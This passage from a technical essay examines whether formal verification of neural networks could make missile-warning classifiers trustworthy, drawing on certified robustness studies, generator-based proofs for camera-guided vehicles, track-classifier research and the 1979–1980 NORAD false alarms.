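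Leino and Fredrikson used a distance of 0.141, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a tile's 12,288 values, each value can change by about a third of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The standard network classified 86.2% of the tiles correctly, but only 74.9% were both correct and certified.

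The classes overlap, which is part of the difficulty. A tile labelled "highway" may also show a field or a river, and the network rejected 39% of the highway tiles. The researchers therefore tried weaker guarantees that allow the network to confuse certain labels.

| Guarantee for EuroSAT | Correct and certified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| Confusion with "highway" or "river" allowed | 79.8% | 17.0% |
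| Confusion between two types of crop also allowed | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| A fixed set of up to three labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |

This idea would suit a warning classifier, because confusing two types of missile is usually a less serious mistake than confusing a missile with a cloud. Engineers could allow the first mistake and demand a guarantee against the second. But the images that were hard to tell apart in 1983 were of missiles and clouds, which no warning system could treat as interchangeable. Rejecting images would not be a complete answer either, because an operator would have to deal with each one, possibly within minutes.

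Brignac and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on 500 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten types of vehicle from the MSTAR dataset. This method classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, the vote was correct for 99.45% of the unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 28.91% at 0.01 and 20% at 0.02, compared with 10% for random guessing. They did not report certified distances.

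The low-noise setting could not have given a very useful certificate. The researchers used 100 noisy copies per image. Even if all 100 receive the same label, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that a noisy copy has at least a 0.933 probability of receiving that label. The smoothing formula then gives a certified distance of about 0.002 × 1.5 = 0.003. The smallest deliberate changes in their tests could add up to a distance of 0.128 across the 16,384 pixels, about 40 times as large. More copies would improve the certificate somewhat, and training the classifier on noisy images might let it tolerate more noise.

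Brignac and colleagues propose replacing the noise with artificial views of the same vehicle from other angles. With ten views, the vote was correct for 94.72% of unaltered images, and accuracy remained high under several kinds of deliberate alteration. The method makes more physical sense for radar than random noise does, but it comes with no proof. The researchers also left attacks designed to get around the defence for later work.

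Results for other sensors are no closer to missile warning. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adapts certified smoothing to classifiers that identify how a radio transmitter encodes its signal. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar images, says that formally verifying object detectors of practical size is usually infeasible with limited computing resources. It uses deliberate attacks instead, which give no guarantee.

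Deliberate deception adds to the difficulty because an opponent can look for conditions that the engineers did not specify. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) describes satellite monitoring as a contest between hiders and seekers, and warns that camouflage designed to fool AI could in theory also create decoys and cause false alarms. Some weaknesses are outside the classifier. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in how thermal cameras process their images. A proof about a network starts from the pixel values the network receives, so it cannot show whether the camera has already distorted them.

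### Replacing the camera with a generator

ACAS Xu has few inputs, and its specifications are stated in physical terms. Researchers have tried to get both properties for networks that read raw sensor data by replacing the sensor with a mathematical model. The best-known study, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), examines a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.)

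Only two physical quantities determine where the aircraft is heading: its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. The network estimates both from the image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values each. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) explains that the researchers reduced them to grey images of 8 by 16 pixels to make verification manageable. The smaller images still had 128 inputs, and there was still no way to define by their pixel values which images show a runway.

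Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the generator, to draw the image the camera would capture at a given position and heading. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes as input p, θ and two extra numbers for other differences between images, such as which part of a dashed centre line is visible.

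The first generator was too complicated for most verification tools, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to copy it. They then connected the simpler generator's output to the input of the steering network. The combined network takes four numbers and produces a steering command, so the verifier doesn't have to search all possible images. With a little over 1,000 ReLUs, it is larger than an ACAS Xu network but still small.

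The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used bound propagation with branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles the network could output for any image from the generator. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds.

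The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, the researchers compared the pixel values of each of the 10,000 training images with those of the closest image the generator can produce. For the generator they chose, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the line at the runway's edge.

This is encouraging, but it shows only that the generator can come close to images it was trained on. Those images all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. A small difference between a real and a generated image could also still change the network's answer. The researchers suggest combining the generator with noise, which would extend the proof to a small neighbourhood around each generated image but would not guarantee that every real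 image lies in one of those neighbourhoods.

The researchers also limited the two extra inputs to values between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. This removed 36% of the possible combinations and barely affected the match with the training images. But the two inputs have no defined physical meaning, so nobody can say which real conditions the missing combinations represented.

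### Giving the generator physical inputs

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this last problem with an image generator whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. A range of inputs then has a clear meaning, so a proof can cover, for example, every brightness between two limits.

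The main test by Akinwande and colleagues is a car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and used a GAN to generate grey camera images of 32 by 32 pixels, but could not determine whether 38% of the cells were safe. Akinwande and colleagues used the same GAN and resolved all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464.

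The work took 1,043 hours on a powerful GPU, nearly all of it on the cells the earlier study had left open. More than half of the safe cells required a method that works backwards from the collision, as Bak and Tran had done when searching for ACAS Xu collisions.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator, which has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN. It reproduced images not used in training more closely than the earlier GAN did. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found unsafe runs in 3,498. Nearly all the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed. If computing time grows as it did for the grey images, the full analysis will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

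To make the system easier to verify, the researchers replaced the part that estimates distance from the image. The original part uses attention, which also makes vision transformers hard to bound. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler replacement but only 10 with the original. The replacement was less accurate, however, with an average error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the original. Designers of a warning system might face the same choice between a more accurate classifier and one they can verify.

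The proofs are stricter than necessary in that they allow the lighting to change completely at each step, 20 times a second. But the training and test images came from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera. The underlying problem, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes it, is that there is no established method for mathematically modelling the wide range of images a system could encounter in the real world.

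For some sensors, engineers can write equations for the readings instead of training a generator to produce them. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry did this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) for a robot with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Simple geometry determines the readings if the positions of the robot and the walls are known. This avoids errors from an imperfectly trained generator but requires an accurate map. Katz, Corso and colleagues point out that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric relationship between the state and the sensor's input.

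### What a sensor model could do for missile warning

Engineers could use a model of an infrared satellite's view to turn the requirement from 1983 into a usable property. The model's inputs might include the position and brightness of a plume, the angle of the Sun, the height and thickness of the clouds, and the satellite's position. Engineers could set the plume's brightness to zero, let the other inputs vary over their full ranges, and require that the classifier never report a launch. They could then write a second property for visible plumes, so that a classifier that never raised an alarm would fail.

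Some parts of this model would be reliable, such as the position of the Sun relative to the satellite, which geometry determines very accurately. Clouds are much harder to model because their shapes vary in ways that a few numbers cannot describe, and each additional number means the proof takes more computation. If sensor noise varies independently in each pixel, a full frame brings back all 262,144 inputs that the model was supposed to remove. The verifier could treat the noise as a small permitted change to each generated image, but it would then have to prove robustness over the whole range of Sun angles and clouds.

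The model also needs checking against real data, but engineers cannot arrange a rare alignment of Sun, cloud and satellite the way they can photograph a runway as often as they like. Simulations can fill some of the gaps, but if the same simulator supplies the images for both training and the proof, any mistake in its physics affects both.

Such a proof would be most useful for a cause of false alarms that engineers already understand. After 1983, they could have added cloud reflections to the model and checked a new classifier at every modelled Sun angle, including those no satellite had yet recorded. Before 1983, they could have used a model that left out the dangerous alignment and validly proved that the classifier would never mistake a cloud for a missile, but the proof would not have prevented the false alarm.

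## Classifiers that read computed tracks

A classifier that reads tracks instead of raw sensor data takes a few numbers in physical units as input, much as the ACAS Xu networks do. The computation needed for a proof is a smaller obstacle for this kind of classifier than for one that reads images. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right property to prove and establishing that the input numbers can be trusted.

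### Software that filters out false missile tracks

In January 2024 C4ISRNET reported that Northrop Grumman was developing a program of this kind, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, for the US Space Force. It would help the operators of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the successor to the Defense Support Program satellites. The program learns from real-world data and compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles.

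Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). If both figures describe the same events, only about five a month are real. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70%. Even at 80%, operators would have about 1,300 events a month to assess, nearly all of them false.

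The filter kept every real track, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many there were. In the usual mix, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. A filter that kept all 83 could still discard up to 3.5% of real missiles, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 real tracks, all of them kept, that limit would fall to 0.03%. Either limit would apply only to missiles like those in the study.

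Accounts differ on what happens to a doubtful track. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the software would still show it to an operator, who would decide. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators have to look at. The difference matters because an operator can correct a wrong label only if the track appears on the screen.

The most valuable property for a filter would be that it never discards a track that a real missile could produce. This would be harder to prove than the ACAS Xu properties because the software analyses "dozens of features", according to Sodders, which is too many for a verifier to split the range of every feature into pieces. However, α,β-CROWN settled all the competition problems on sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. The public accounts do not describe the model, which may not be a neural network.

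It is also unclear whether the software is in use. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use was due to begin in 2025. In September of that year, the Space Force accepted new data-processing software for missile warning, but Space Operations Command's announcement does not mention false-track reduction.

### Networks that classify missiles by their flight

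Academic researchers have published more detail, and some of their networks are much smaller than those of ACAS Xu. *Real Time Classification of Ballistic Missiles for Defence Applications* (Singh, 2015) distinguishes missiles with ranges of 400, 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres using four inputs: speed, altitude, acceleration and specific energy (energy per kilogram). By the thesis's formulas, three classes need about 20 hidden units. These are sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, rather than ReLUs.

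With simulated radar noise, the network labelled between 88% and 98% of readings correctly, depending on the class and the run. Overall accuracy was around 93%, slightly below the "above 95%" in the abstract of the journal version, *Dynamic classification of ballistic missiles using neural networks and hidden Markov models* (2014). Each percentage appears to be based on 300 readings along a single simulated flight, so it is weak evidence of how the network would do on other flights.

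Specific energy is v²/2 + gh, where v is speed, h is altitude and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so only three of the four inputs can vary freely. A property that set separate limits on each input would also cover impossible tracks, such as one with the speed and altitude of a helicopter and the energy of a missile. A verifier could then report a counterexample that no real object could produce.

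A more serious obstacle is that Singh's network retrains during the flight. It starts with eight sample readings for each class. When a new reading matches a class, the reading replaces that class's oldest sample, and the program calculates new weights. Training takes 75 milliseconds, and a new reading arrives every 100 milliseconds. The ACAS Xu proofs hold because those networks' weights stay fixed, but a proof about Singh's network could be out of date a tenth of a second later. For a proof to remain valid, engineers would have to freeze the weights.

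Other studies report even better results, also from simulations. Liting (2018), in *Deep Learning, Neural Networks and Aerospace Applications*, separated three similar classes of short-range rocket with 100% accuracy within milliseconds of flight. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, also reached 100% with a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between classes. It did better than a neural network. These scores show that the simulated classes are easy to tell apart, but not how closely the simulator matches a foreign missile that nobody has been able to inspect.

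Small networks can also have inputs that would be useless for warning. In *Classification of Dynamic Objects Using a Multilayer Perceptron*, Peleshchak, Koshtura and colleagues classified artillery projectiles from 18 inputs. These include the place of the explosion and the flight time, which nobody knows until the projectile has landed. The paper describes one input in two different ways, so that input may be the projectile's class, which the network is meant to predict.

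Dichter's *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* is the main exception to the reliance on artificial data. Dichter collected altitudes and speeds from the webcasts of 122 space launches. The program compares a new launch with every stored one, stretching or compressing time to get the best match, and labels it using the three closest launches. It does not use a neural network.

| Study | Inputs | Model | Data | Correct |
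|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 4 | about 20 hidden units | simulated flights | 88–98% of readings |
| Peleshchak and colleagues | 18 | 41 hidden units, 953 parameters | generated from a radar's specifications | 95.9% |
| Dichter | 2 per second | comparison with past launches | 122 real launches | 87–100% by rocket type, after 30 seconds |

Some recent models are much harder to verify. *Missile trajectory prediction method based on LSTM and 1DCNN* (Song and Xu, 2023) combines a convolutional network with an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The combination reached 84.8% on test data, compared with 71.8% and 76.4% for the two parts alone. Even one minute of readings, at four numbers per second, makes 240 inputs. An LSTM also multiplies values that both depend on the input, which is one reason vision transformers are hard to bound.

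### A constructed example with six inputs

An invented example with round numbers illustrates what a proof about a track classifier would involve. The network has six inputs and 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50. It protects a square area that extends 1,000 kilometres from its centre in each direction.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x | projected impact point, kilometres east of the centre | −10,000 to 10,000 |
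| y | projected impact point, kilometres north of the centre | −10,000 to 10,000 |
| v | speed, kilometres per second | 0 to 8 |
| h | altitude, kilometres | 0 to 2,000 |
| γ | angle of climb, degrees | −90 to 90 |
| t | time since launch, seconds | 0 to 2,400 |

The network scores three labels, "attack", "other launch" and "harmless", and outputs the label with the highest score. The property is that the network never outputs "attack" if the projected impact point is at least 200 kilometres outside the defended area.

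"Outside" is not a single box of inputs, but four boxes cover it. The impact point can be at least 1,200 kilometres east, west, north or south of the centre. For the eastern box, the verifier looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints:

- 1,200 ≤ x ≤ 10,000, with the other five inputs anywhere in their ranges
- for each hidden unit, before = the weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a bias
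- for each hidden unit, after = max(0, before)
- score(attack) ≥ score(other launch)
- score(attack) ≥ score(harmless)

The last two lines negate the requirement. A solution would be a track that the network could label an attack even though its projected impact point is at least 200 kilometres outside the area. If none of the four boxes contains a solution, the property holds.

This network would have 13,253 parameters, 52 fewer than an ACAS Xu network. With the sixth input, a verifier that cut every range into 10 parts would have to bound a million boxes instead of 100,000, which is still manageable. The four boxes together cover more than 98% of all possible inputs, so the closest comparisons are ACAS Xu properties 1 and 7, which cover every direction and heading. The best programs now settle both within seconds and could probably decide this property in seconds or minutes.

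The uncertainty comes mainly from training. The ACAS Xu networks learned to copy expected penalties, which mostly change gradually, while a classifier learns from labels, so its scores may change more abruptly. The margin helps because it gives the network 200 kilometres to switch from "attack" to another label.

A counterexample might be a track that cannot exist, such as an object at 2,000 kilometres altitude ten seconds after launch. Engineers could exclude it by adding the constraint h ≤ 8t, since nothing in the permitted range travels faster than 8 kilometres per second. A solver can use this constraint directly because it is linear. The formula for specific energy would be harder to use because it contains the square of the speed.

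### What the proof would leave open

The property itself is flawed, regardless of the network. While a missile's engine burns, its projected impact point is where it would land if the engine stopped at that moment. That point starts near the launch site and moves towards the target. For a missile fired from 10,000 kilometres away, the point reaches the defended area only in the last few seconds of a burn of several minutes. The property therefore forbids the label "attack" for almost all the time that an infrared satellite can detect the plume.

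Engineers could treat "other launch" as a provisional answer during the burn, or apply the property only from t = 400, when the engines of most such missiles have stopped. With the second option, the proof would guarantee nothing during the burn. A verifier would not reveal the problem, because it would report either version as proved if the network satisfied it.

The property also does nothing to prevent missed attacks. Engineers might guard against those by requiring that the network never output "harmless" when a fast, high object is heading for the defended area. But a crew capsule returning from orbit is also fast and high, and it may be heading for a landing site inside that area. To exempt such capsules from the requirement, the engineers would need further inputs, such as a list of expected landings.

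Even a well-chosen property applies to the numbers the tracker supplies, which may be wrong. The simulated radar in Singh's tests had an angular error of 2 milliradians, which shifts a missile's measured position sideways by about 2 kilometres at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. A speed calculated from two such readings a tenth of a second apart could be wrong by more than 20 kilometres per second. Trackers therefore smooth many readings with a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction of the object's position. The prediction relies on assumptions about how the object moves, so the estimate becomes less accurate when the object moves differently.

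At intercontinental range, an error of one metre per second in a missile's speed when its engine stops moves the impact point by several kilometres. A margin of 200 kilometres therefore covers an error of only a few dozen metres per second in a speed of about 7,000. Engineers could widen the margin, but the filter's usual assumptions about noise make large errors unlikely but set no upper limit on them. The tracker may also merge two closely spaced objects into one track, a weakness Peck reported in existing tools.

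The computed impact point may be misleading if the missile is unfamiliar. Dunham (2020) argues that US missile warning still assumes parabolic paths to predictable targets, although most missiles of potential adversaries can manoeuvre. Hypersonic glide vehicles, the extreme case, skip up and down and weave from side to side (Kwon, 2025), so a projection of their current course may end far from their target. A weapon that first enters orbit, the subject of *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), has no impact point until it slows down. The tracker would still have to supply values for x and y. If its software entered zeros, it would place the impact at the centre of the defended area.

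More training data may help with new missiles, but only once somebody has observed or simulated them. Dichter's program made more mistakes on launches that followed unusual paths, because it had no similar past launch to compare them with. Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues, in *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation*, trained a network on simulated ballistic trajectories, of which they generated 8,000, and still found that some properties of a missile were inherently hard to infer from its flight. *A Machine Learning Approach to Classify Hypersonic Vehicle Trajectories* (2021) found that accuracy improved as time passed after liftoff, but a warning system cannot wait long. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) treats the need for more flight data as a major limitation.

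*Conformal prediction for hypersonic flight vehicle classification* (Xi, Zhuang and Chen, 2022) offers a statistical guarantee for classifying these vehicles instead of a proof. It applies the conformal method that NNV uses for large networks. The guarantee would not cover an opponent's new weapon.

Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers would add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared. Retraining on the new data produces a different network, so the old proofs no longer apply, but engineers could repeat a proof before every release if it takes only minutes.

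With the proof in place, an opponent could not trick the network into reporting an attack by varying a missile's speed, altitude or angle, as long as the projected impact point stayed outside the margin. But an opponent who knew the margin could aim a manoeuvring missile 250 kilometres outside the area and steer it inwards late in its flight. The proof would guarantee that the network did not report an attack before the missile turned.

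### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

An opponent might also try to insert false tracks, but the best-known case of false input was an accident. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the data from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and found within minutes that the alarm was false.

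A perfectly verified classifier would still have reported an attack. The test scenario imitated a real attack, so its tracks would have had plausible speeds and altitudes, and impact points inside the defended area. The property in the constructed example would not have applied to them, and "attack" would have been the correct label for those inputs. A more accurate classifier would have been more certain to raise the false alarm. The error was in the source of the data, which the six inputs do not identify.

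In June 1980, displays at US command posts twice showed incoming missiles, although NORAD's sensors had detected no attack. A 46-cent chip had failed in NORAD's communications equipment. The equipment continually sent messages to confirm that the lines were working, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

Even if a classifier in that system had labelled every track correctly, the displays would still have been wrong. A proof about the network would have covered neither fault, because the 1979 fault came before the classification step and the 1980 fault came after it. In both cases, people discovered the error by comparing the warning with a separate source of information. A check value in each message could also have exposed the 1980 chip failure. The sender calculates this value from the message's contents, and the receiver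 can repeat the calculation and reject a message that has changed on the way.

### Whether a full specification makes the network unnecessary

If engineers can specify exactly when a classifier should report an attack, they could run that specification as a program instead of using a network. This objection is particularly strong for the constructed example, where a single rule could remove "attack" from the available labels whenever x or y is at least 1,200 kilometres from the centre. The rule would enforce the property whatever the network had learned, so nobody would have to verify the network.

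ACAS Xu's lookup table specified its behavior completely, but it did not fit on aircraft computers, so networks were still useful for compressing it. That reason for using networks barely applies to missile warning, where ground stations have far more room for computers and there is no table to compress.

Engineers can often specify part of the right behaviour but not all of it. Nobody has a formula that separates SBIRS's real tracks from its false ones, which is why Northrop Grumman trained its software on past examples. Proving a partial property can exclude some serious errors and leave the remaining decisions to what the network has learned. But when the property forbids certain outputs for a given range of inputs, a rule can do the same. Engineers should use the rule in those cases, because it is simpler and safer than a proof about the network.

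Verification is more useful when a property compares several inputs. For example, engineers might require that a 1% change in the estimated speed never turn "harmless" into "attack". To enforce this with a rule, the system would have to check a whole neighbourhood of every track as it arrived. A verifier can check an entire region in advance. It can also expose a fault that a rule would hide. If the network labels a track as an attack when its impact point is 5,000 kilometres away, it has probably learned something wrong that affects other tracks too.

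The rule would be ordinary software, like the tracker and the programs that handle messages. Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, but they are starting to take much less work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, it first had to fix bugs it found.

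Those proofs concern security properties, such as the absence of certain memory errors. A tracker could satisfy all of them and still calculate the wrong impact point. Engineers could also prove that the program implements its Kalman filter correctly, but this would not show that a missile moves as the filter's equations assume. The 1979 fault would be easier to address. If every test record carried a permanent mark, engineers could try to prove that no marked record reaches the live display. They could state that property without defining what an attack looks like, because it concerns the path of the data through the software.
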